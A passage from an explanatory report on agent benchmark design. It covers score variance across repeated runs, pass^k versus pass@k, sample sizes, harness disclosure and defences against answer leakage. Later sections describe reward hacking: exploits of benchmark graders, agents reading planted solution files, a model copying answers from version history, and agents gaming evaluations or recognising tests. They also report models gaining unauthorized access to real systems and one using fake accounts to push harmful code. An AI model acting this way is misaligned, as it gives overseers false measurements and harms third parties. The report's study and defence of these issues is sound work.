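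Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes and didn't measurably change the success rate. Larger amounts made some tasks easier, because an agent could install large statistics packages instead of writing the calculation itself. Anthropic therefore advises designers to specify both the guaranteed amount of resources and the limit at which the system stops a task.

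Designers also have to decide which parts of a run should repeat. For a refund, the lookups and the decision should repeat, but the phrasing hardly matters. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two models 100 times on each of two office tasks and counted the runs whose full record exactly matched the most common record. A harness that forced a fixed order of steps raised this share in one of the four model-task combinations, from 42% to 55%, but lowered it in two others, from 79% to 68% and from 56% to 38%. The tasks succeeded in at least 97% of runs throughout. The records differed mostly in the wording of the plans. Dhage then required plans in a fixed format and recorded only the checked version, which raised the shares to between 98% and 100%. Part of that gain comes from no longer recording the wording.

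### Ten runs of the same coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software. They ran three open models in each of two harnesses, ten times at the temperature each model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word. This gave 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

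| Model | Harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

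The best and worst scores from ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical here, two runs of the same agent differ by at least two points about a third of the time. A team that ran such an agent ten times and published only the best score would overstate the agent's average by about 2.3 points on average.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs more alike. Bjarnason and colleagues point to rounding and to how servers batch requests as causes of the remaining variation. The setting also lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved, by 11 percentage points in one harness and 15 in the other. A designer who sets the temperature to 0 for reproducibility may therefore get a worse agent whose results vary just as much.

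Half of all pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs in nano-agent differed by the fifth token (a word or part of a word) at the suggested temperature, and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, then the model wrote that it would "search" in one run and "check" in the other. After writing "search", it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. After writing "check", it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

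Bjarnason and colleagues describe a cascade that starts with an early difference between attempts, but such a difference often doesn't change whether the agent solves the task. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts, although its attempts diverged almost immediately.

These are coding tasks, where ordinary tests grade the result, there is no simulated user, and only the agent changes the code. In customer-service tasks, the simulated customer and the judge can also make mistakes. Suppose an agent decides correctly in 95% of attempts, the simulated customer behaves correctly in 90%, and the judge is right in 90%. If any mistake causes a failure, the agent passes about 77% of attempts. The standard deviation of a single result, √(p(1 − p)), then nearly doubles, from 0.22 to 0.42.

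Benchmarks for hidden information also tend to have fewer tasks. The standard deviation of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would be about 4.7 points on 50 tasks of similar difficulty.

### Two measures of repeated success: pass@k and pass^k

An average over several runs still doesn't tell a shop whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

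pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of ten attempts has C(10, 4) = 210 possible groups of four attempts. In C(6, 4) = 15 of them every attempt succeeds, and in C(4, 4) = 1 none does, so pass^4 is 15/210 = 7% and pass@4 is 209/210 = 99.5%.

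If an agent's true chance of success on a task is p, estimates of pass^k average p^k and estimates of pass@k average 1 − (1 − p)^k. A steady agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and an erratic agent that has a 60% chance of solving each task both score 60% on a single run, on average.

| k | Steady: pass^k | Steady: pass@k | Erratic: pass^k | Erratic: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
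| 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 13% | 97% |
| 8 | 60% | 60% | 2% | 99.9% |

Real agents are in between. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, a gap of 37.4 points between the last two figures. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, which the paper's summary mislabels as the largest gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time.

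pass@k suits work where someone can cheaply check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with tests. It is a poor measure for refund decisions, because the shop can't tell which of four decisions was right, and because an agent that flips a coin between paying and refusing reaches a pass@4 of 94%. Its pass^4 is only 6%.

A stable overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of GLM-5.1 with the same setup, in which the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed only 15 of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in the first run and 0.10 in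 the third. Its best run equaled Claude Opus's, so comparing only their best runs would have missed this inconsistency.

Consistency also isn't enough by itself, because an agent can fail consistently. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent that solved 32.1% of tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.69, and another that solved 65.4% with a consistency of 0.31. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as separate from capability, and a report needs to include both the solve rate and the consistency score.

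### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose one agent really succeeds in 60% of attempts and another in 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent attempts per agent must be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the required sample size grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

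| True success rates | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 78 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,500 |
| 60% and 62% | about 9,300 |

A benchmark of 50 tasks that each agent attempts once can therefore reliably detect only a gap of about 24 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of full runs instead. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts, about half the number in the table for a two-point gap. Their calculation needs fewer attempts because it only tests whether one agent is better on these 500 tasks.

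Even a few repeats can show which places in a ranking are stable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, ran eight agents three times. The same agent came first in every round, although its score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%, and the second and last places never changed. The third and fourth agents swapped places, as did the fifth, sixth and seventh, so a fair table would list each of these two groups as tied.

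### Repeated tasks, new tasks and paired comparisons

The attempts in the sample-size formula have to be independent, and 30 attempts at each of 50 tasks don't count as 1,500 independent ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise is the variation between attempts at the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a task reduces only the first. For N tasks with m attempts each, the standard error of the score is

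√[(variance between tasks + variance between attempts / m) / N]

The table applies this to the steady and erratic agents, and to a mixed agent whose variance comes equally from the two sources. The figures are in percentage points.

| Design | Steady | Mixed | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one attempt each | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 tasks, 30 attempts each | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,500 tasks, one attempt each | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

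Repeating runs is useless for the steady agent, because it gives the same answers every time. We need new tasks to find out whether it solves 60% of refund requests in general or was lucky with these 50. The new tasks have to differ in more than names and prices, because fifty copies of one task with those details changed mostly test the same thing again.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs each combination of model and harness 52 times on a single coding task. This measures the variation on that task well, but the results may not carry over to other tasks. Repeats are still necessary for estimating pass^k, so a designer with a fixed budget might run every task once and a random sample of them eight times.

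Paired comparison makes better use of the same tasks. Both agents attempt every task, and the designer analyzes the difference on each one, so a hard task that defeats both agents no longer adds noise. Suppose both agents solve 55% of tasks, only the better one solves another 10%, and only the weaker one solves another 5%. Their scores are 65% and 60%, as before, but they disagree on only 15% of tasks. The variance of the difference per task is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, so the required number of tasks is

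n = 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025 ≈ 460

That is less than a third of the 1,470 for separate sets of tasks. Replaying poker deals with the seats swapped works on the same principle.

Pairing helps less with erratic agents. If the two agents' results on a task are independent, the agents disagree on 47% of tasks and the calculation gives 1,470 again. Repeating each task and comparing the averages then reduces the prediction noise, so pairing and repetition work well together. In either case, the designer should treat the task as the unit when calculating a confidence interval. Treating 30 attempts at one task as 30 independent pieces of evidence makes the interval far too narrow.

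### Repeated runs of LiveMCPBench and ARC-AGI-3

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench. Its scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks solved) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two such runs would typically differ by about six points.

Both the agent's actions and the judge's self-written criteria varied between these runs. The paper's methods section attributes the whole range to the evaluation, but its appendix correctly says that the agent contributed too. To separate the two sources, a designer could save one set of trajectories and grade it repeatedly, first with the same criteria and then with newly written ones. The first test measures how often the judge's grades change under fixed criteria, and the second adds the effect of new criteria. Any remaining variation in full reruns comes from the agent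 and its environment.

If the 95 tasks varied independently, the standard deviation could not exceed √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, and would be lower if the agent always solved some tasks and always failed others. The measured 5.4 points could exceed this limit by chance, or because many tasks went wrong together, for example when a shared tool was slow during some runs. Averaging would reduce this effect if the runs were on different days, but not if all ten fell in the same slow period.

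Lehmann and Vahdati had language models write and revise their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, then ran one finished harness ten times with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 20 games. The scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with an average of 48.53 and a standard deviation of 3.99. The games follow fixed rules and a program calculates the score, so nearly all the variation must come from the model and the servers it ran on.

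Single games varied much more, with a median standard deviation of 18.8 points. Averaging over 20 games reduces that to about 4.2 points (18.8 / √20). Lehmann and Vahdati originally recorded a score of 53.56, which was the second highest of the ten and five points above the average. Their conclusion for this harness still holds, because the first version scored only 20.38. For most of the other harnesses in the study, the two revisions changed the score by less than five points, so a single run can't show whether those revisions helped.

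Variation between runs is often concentrated in a few tasks. *GameWorld* (2026) reran a benchmark of 34 games ten times and found that results were similar across runs for most games but very different for a few, such as *Wordle* and *Hextris*. Running extra attempts on those few games is the most efficient way to make such a benchmark more precise.

Repeats can be too expensive for the largest models. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that it uses a single run. One run of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings.

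### One harness for everyone, or a description of each

Repeating runs doesn't help if two agents used different harnesses and the report compares only their models. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper from May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often affects results on long tasks more than the choice among leading models does. They accept comparisons in which every model uses the same harness, or in which the designer tests several models in several harnesses and reports the effect of each. In both cases, the report has to describe the harness.

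Their own experiment tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness had almost no error handling. The improved harness condensed the history and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
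|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and a different model ranked first under each harness. This ratio is partly a result of the design, since Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately built very different harnesses. They don't claim that the ratio holds generally.

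The changes in ranking are also weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals between pairs of models, but two of them depend on Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by one success in 200 attempts. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point, which is unusually close. Even the steadiest agent's scores in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues would typically differ by about two points between runs of 100 tasks, so the close agreement here may understate the uncertainty.

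Bjarnason and colleagues' results show that the choice of harness can change how two models compare, although their study wasn't about this question. In nano-agent, Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview (63.5% versus 31.4%). In R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-preview, the two were nearly level at 34.9% and 34.4%. With ten runs of each, chance can't explain the difference. Anyone who tested both models in only one of these harnesses would have reached a clear conclusion that the other harness contradicted.

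OpenAI raised a similar objection to ARC-AGI-3's generic harness in July 2026. That harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. It has an interest in the higher score, but its customers also get those settings.

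ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a test of all models under the same minimal conditions. Since September 2026 it has also reported results with the provider's own memory features. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the provider's features. The 99.9% in the announcement came from a lower reasoning setting. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet sees "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but accepts this if the report clearly states the settings and the cost.

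Zhang and colleagues also answer four objections to their position:

- **Better models will make the harness unimportant.** They reply that harnesses have become more elaborate as models have improved. GPT-6 Astra's gap of 36 points supports them, at least for tasks that need a long memory.
- **A standard harness is enough.** They accept it as one valid method, but any standard suits some models better than others and hides what a better harness could achieve.
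- **The harness shifts all scores alike, so the ranking is safe.** Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview are a clear counterexample.
- **Users get the model and harness together, so separating them is artificial.** They agree for someone choosing a product, but a table that ranks models makes a claim about the models alone.

Designers can therefore both fix one harness and disclose each one. They can run every model in a shared harness and again in the one its developer recommends, then publish both scores with a description of each harness. This doubles the number of attempts, but it need not be expensive for smaller models. The 1,800 attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment cost about $216.

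### What a report must state

1. **Tasks.** The version of the benchmark, the tasks that the agent attempted, and the reason for leaving any out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solved 334 of them would score 70.0% of the 477, but 66.8% if the missing ones counted as failures.
2. **Model.** The exact version, the company whose servers ran it, the dates, the temperature and the reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings.
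3. **Harness.** Ideally the code. Otherwise, the description should include the prompts, the tools and their error messages, the limits on steps and time, the treatment of long histories, the rules for retrying and stopping, any checks of the agent's work, and what the agent may do without permission. Zhang and colleagues provide a form for this, which they call a Harness Card.
4. **Environment.** The saved starting state, the seeds, the way time passes, and the guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power.
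5. **Simulated user.** The model version, the full prompt and the measured error rates, since simulator faults also lower pass^k.
6. **Grader.** The code and answer key or, for a model judge, its version, prompt and criteria, and how often it changes its verdict on the same trajectory.
7. **Runs.** The number of attempts per task, the score of every run, and whether the headline figure is an average, a single run or the best one.
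8. **Discarded attempts.** The rule for repeating an attempt after a technical fault, fixed before the runs begin. Dhage repeated only requests that failed with specific server errors, which keeps a researcher from rerunning attempts that merely went badly.
9. **Uncertainty.** The confidence interval, the method behind it, and whether it covers only these tasks or new ones as well.
10. **Records and cost.** The trajectories with the grader's verdicts, so that others can grade them again without paying for new runs, and the price of one full run.

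## Keeping answers out of reach, and agents that recognise a test

Publishing the answer key and the trajectories makes a result easy to check, but it also reveals where every parcel is. An agent that obtains either one doesn't need to open the order log.

Leaks are especially harmful in these benchmarks because the hidden fact is what makes the task difficult. Once an agent can read it, the task no longer tests decisions under uncertainty. In the tiger problem, the best possible average score is 5.16 for an agent that has to listen and 10 for one that knows where the tiger is. An average well above 5.16 over many episodes would therefore be strong evidence of a leak. This check only works if looking for the hidden fact lowers the score. If opening the log carries no penalty, an agent that hasn't seen the leak can also score 100%, and the designer has to search the trajectories for correct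 payments made without a lookup.

An agent can get the answer by reading it or tampering with the grader during the run, by remembering the task from its training data, or by exploiting a pattern in how the designer generated the tasks.

### BenchJack: access to the answer or grader during a run

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task, and sorts their causes into eight classes.

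| Class of flaw | What it could mean in the refund tasks |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share one environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can read the folder with the expected refunds |
| Running the agent's output as code | The grader executes text from the agent's reply |
| Instructions to the judge | A model judge obeys a sentence in the agent's message |
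| Weak text matching | A reply that lists every possible amount passes |
| Gaps in the grading logic | An attempt counts as valid when the grader crashes |
| Trust in unverified results | The grader accepts a result file that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights that the task doesn't require |

Weak text matching and gaps in the logic cause grading errors even without tampering. The other classes matter mainly when an agent looks for a way around the task.

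The researchers then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. It maps how the benchmark runs and grades attempts, lists the flaws, and writes an exploit intended to score as high as possible without solving any tasks. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and rely only on information and actions available to a model under test.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld, without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit scored below 90% because the tasks vary too much. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how exposed a benchmark is, because most flaws affect either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough for a near-perfect score. Poor isolation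 and trust in unverified results were the most common main flaws, each affecting four of the ten benchmarks.

A second coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues gave those four, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, up to three rounds. The share fell below 10% in all of them and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld, where BenchJack found no further exploits, though a stronger auditor might. Repairs to the code didn't help much in benchmarks where the agent and the grader run in the same process, because the designer has to separate the two.

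These results don't show that developers or their models obtained any reported score this way. BenchJack studies a benchmark's code before it writes an exploit, while an agent under test usually sees only its task. The WebArena exploit also uses a stand-in model that answers for both the agent and the judge. An agent under test could not normally arrange that, so this exploit seems to break BenchJack's rule. The ten benchmarks mostly cover software and computer use, so we can't infer from the results how vulnerable a benchmark with a simulated customer is to such exploits.

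Agents sometimes take such shortcuts, though. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the software's version history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%, or somewhat higher if it could have solved some of those tasks without copying.

### How often agents use a planted shortcut

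A designer can plant a shortcut in a benchmark to measure how often agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with TextArena, a collection of text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Its version, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, also gives the agent a small simulated file system. One file contains the solution in some single-player games, while in two-player games one contains the opponent's private prompt, which may include the lowest offer the opponent will accept. A program records whether the agent opens these files, so no judge has to interpret its behavior.

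Twelve models played each game in five attempts of three rounds. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent read the planted file at least once.

| Model | Read the solution | Read the opponent's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 34.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
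| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| **Average of all twelve** | **12.7** | **17.5** |

Rates differ widely between models, and a model's rate for one file is a poor guide to its rate for the other. o3 often read solutions but never read an opponent's prompt, while GLM-5.1 did the reverse. Most of the percentages for prompts correspond to 35 attempts per model, so even a model that never read one in those attempts could have a true rate of up to about 8%.

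In separate experiments with five models, Roth and colleagues varied the conditions:

- **Difficulty.** They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffles. Most models then took the planted shortcuts more often.
- **Instructions.** Telling the agent to follow the rules lowered the rates, and explicitly forbidding exploits lowered them further, but not to zero.
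- **Pressure.** Telling the agent that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect. Claude and Gemini even took fewer shortcuts under more pressure.
- **Effort.** Agents read the solution less often when it was deeper in the file system or encrypted.

Because of the effect of difficulty, shortcuts are most likely to inflate scores on the tasks that should separate the best agents.

Opening a planted file isn't always cheating. The standard prompts gave the agent access to the file system and didn't forbid it to read other files. In two-player games, the prompt even mentioned summaries of past matches in the folder that held the planted files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. But they also report reasoning in which models described their actions as a cheat or an exploit. In ten-game Wordle runs, after reading the solution once, a model almost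 always did so again.

Designers of hidden-information benchmarks often want agents to be curious. An agent that opens every file about an order is being thorough, even if one of those files is the answer key. The prompt should therefore state which sources the agent may use, and the planted answer key should be clearly outside them.

### Why the win rate without shortcuts can mislead

Roth and colleagues also report a *hack-free win rate*, the share of games an agent wins among those in which it took no planted shortcut. This excludes wins that relied on a shortcut, but the remaining games may not be a representative sample. If the agent reads the solution mostly in hard games, excluding those games leaves an easier set.

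The invented figures below are for 100 games, half of them easy and half hard.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Win rate if the agent never took a shortcut | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Games in which it reads the solution | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Games left | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Wins in the games left | 40.5 | 6 | 46.5 |

The hack-free win rate is 46.5 out of 65, or about 72%, although the agent would win only 60% of all games honestly. An equally skilled agent that never read a solution would score 60% and rank below it. The same bias arises if the agent opens the file only when a game is going badly.

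The difficulty experiment makes this bias plausible in the real data. In the games with a planted solution, o3 had a hack-free win rate of 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 73%. But o3 read the solution in 29% of attempts, compared with 2% for Claude, so selection could have raised o3's win rate much more than Claude's.

A designer can bound the honest win rate by counting the excluded games first as losses and then as wins, which gives a range of 46.5% to 81.5% in the example. A better solution is to remove the planted files and rerun every game.

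### Tasks the model has seen before

An agent with no access to the answer key can still know the answers if its developer trained the model on them. This is called *contamination*, and it can happen by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test tasks. It replaced its chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set it hadn't trained on.

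If the agent can search the web, it may find the answers during the run. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts online. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and software discussions. In some attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. Encryption can keep an answer out of ordinary search results, but it is a weak defense if the agent can find the key.

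Designers can test for memorized answers by changing the hidden fact and leaving the first screen as it was. In the refund tasks, this means using the same customers and messages, but with each returned parcel now delivered and each delivered parcel now returned. Suppose an agent acts from memory in a share m of the public tasks and otherwise succeeds with probability s. Its expected scores are

public tasks: m + (1 − m)s

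changed tasks: (1 − m)s

The score drops by m, the share of tasks the agent remembers. If the agent remembers a third of the tasks and solves 70% of the others, its score falls from 80% on the original tasks to 47% on the changed ones. It would score 70% on completely new tasks, so the changed tasks reveal memorisation much more clearly. This assumes that the agent trusts its memory. If it checks the log anyway, the drop will be smaller, but its memory will also do less damage.

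### Patterns left by a task generator

Generating tasks with a program makes them harder to memorize, but only if the designer keeps generating new ones. NetArena, a benchmark of computer-network tasks, generates its questions automatically. Wang and colleagues found that NetArena's public files contained all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications.

A generator can also leave patterns that reveal the hidden state. Suppose the program creates all the returned parcels before the delivered ones, so the returned parcels have lower order numbers. Unlike an ordinary surface cue, this pattern isn't noticeable in a single task, but a model trained on thousands of tasks could learn it. Shuffling the order numbers would remove this pattern. To look for others, a designer could have a colleague independently write a second generator, then compare an agent's scores on the two sets of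 tasks. If people find both sets equally hard but the agent scores much lower on the second, it has probably learned something about the first generator.

Random seeds can cause a similar leak. If the generator is public, an agent that learns the seed could in principle reproduce the task, including its hidden state. Designers who use seeds to make runs repeatable should keep the seeds out of the environment and publish them only after testing.

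### What each defense costs

The table compares four defenses.

| Defense | What it prevents or detects | What it misses | Cost to openness and repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grader | Tampering, and reading the answer during a run | Memorized tasks and generator patterns | Little, since the code can stay public |
| Newly generated tasks | Memorized answers | Generator patterns | Scores on different tasks are harder to compare, and seeds must stay secret until the test is over |
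| Private test set | Most memorized answers | Answers that the agent can reach during the run | Outsiders can't check the answer key or repeat the test |
| Planted markers | Detects access but doesn't prevent it | Shortcuts the designer didn't plan, and agents that recognize the marker | The marker must stay secret, and the designer must replace it once it is public |

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, combines several of these defenses. It freezes the agent's submission and grades it in a separate environment without internet access. During the task, the agent can search only a copy of the web from October 1, 2026. This keeps later leaks out, although the researchers note that it doesn't control what a model already knows. Before accepting a task, they told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the work, and in some of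 these trials gave them the grader's source code.

Some agents still cheated. In 2,912 attempts, the researchers changed eight scores to zero because deliberate cheating had affected the graded work. Other attempts that involved cheating had already scored zero. The changes didn't affect the ranking.

The agents scored 18 points lower on average on hidden cases than on the cases they could test against, so a benchmark that graded only the known cases would have overstated how well the solutions work. The drop isn't a measure of cheating, because an honest solution can also do worse on hidden cases.

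Separating agent and grader can take a lot of work. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents the original files of scientific machine-learning benchmarks and asked them to improve the results. In 5 of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for example by using test data to choose a model or by reporting only favorable results. The researchers then built a new set of 25 tasks in which the agent never has access to the test data and a separate agent computes the score. A third agent audited the attempts and flagged none.

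The separation probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the researchers also repaired unclear metrics and data splits, and the two sets of tasks differ. To prepare the new set, people reproduced every published baseline, and two reviewers checked each task. Only ten of 497 candidate benchmarks from one conference passed the selection.

Keeping a test set private also makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. Cuadron and colleagues could correct 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline answer keys because the tasks were public. If the tasks had been private, those errors might still be lowering scores. One compromise is to publish the grader and a sample of tasks, let a few outside reviewers check the private ones, and publish each private set when a new one replaces it. Others can then check old results, but they can't rely on the retired set to test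 newer models, which may have been trained on it.

### Agents that suspect a test

Even if an agent can't reach the answers, it may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. In the refund tasks, an agent that suspects a trap might check the log more carefully than it would for a real customer. Another might take less care because it reasons that no real customer will lose money. In both cases, the score would poorly predict how the agent behaves in use.

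Anthropic looks for this in its automated behavioral audits. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this is linked to a specific choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the figures from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

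| Model | Transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema criticizes the system card for leaving open how much the awareness changes behavior, and in which direction. A choice in one of those transcripts could have been more cautious, more careless or irrelevant to the outcome. The share itself is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. And the audits may look more like tests than an ordinary refund request does, so the 43% may not apply to customer service.

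Suppose an agent opens the log for 60% of real requests and suspects a test in 40% of the benchmark's tasks. If suspicion raises its rate of opening the log by 30 percentage points, the measured rate will be 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 72%. If suspicion lowers the rate by 30 points, the measured rate will be 48%, and if it has no effect, 60%. A designer who knows only how often the agent suspects a test can't work out how far to correct the score, or in which direction.

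A small experiment gives some evidence that telling a model it is being tested can make it less likely to take a shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a planted shortcut and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to the system card because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

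peralice calls the work very tentative. It used a single environment, and telling a model that it is in a test isn't the same as the model suspecting it. The added line may also have worked as a warning that someone was watching. But on a Terminal-Bench task with a real flaw that nobody had planted, Fable 5.2 did exploit the grader. Its low rate of planted shortcuts may therefore partly reflect skill at recognizing them, which would make planted markers less useful for testing newer models.

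In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer in an attempt to get harmful code accepted. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

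Agents can also have good reason to believe that a real situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The cases show that telling a model in its prompt that nothing is real is no substitute for isolating the environment, though they can't show on their own whether the models would have held back if they had known the systems were real.

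A designer can measure some of the effect by running the same refund tasks in three versions: unchanged, with a line stating that they are part of a benchmark, and with a neutral line of similar length. If only the benchmark line changes how often the agent opens the log, believing that it is being tested probably affects its behavior. If the benchmark line changes nothing, either the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, or it already suspected a test in every version. To tell which, the designer needs to compare how often the agent opens the log in the test tasks and in records of real refund requests, matched by the carrier's status and the customer's history.
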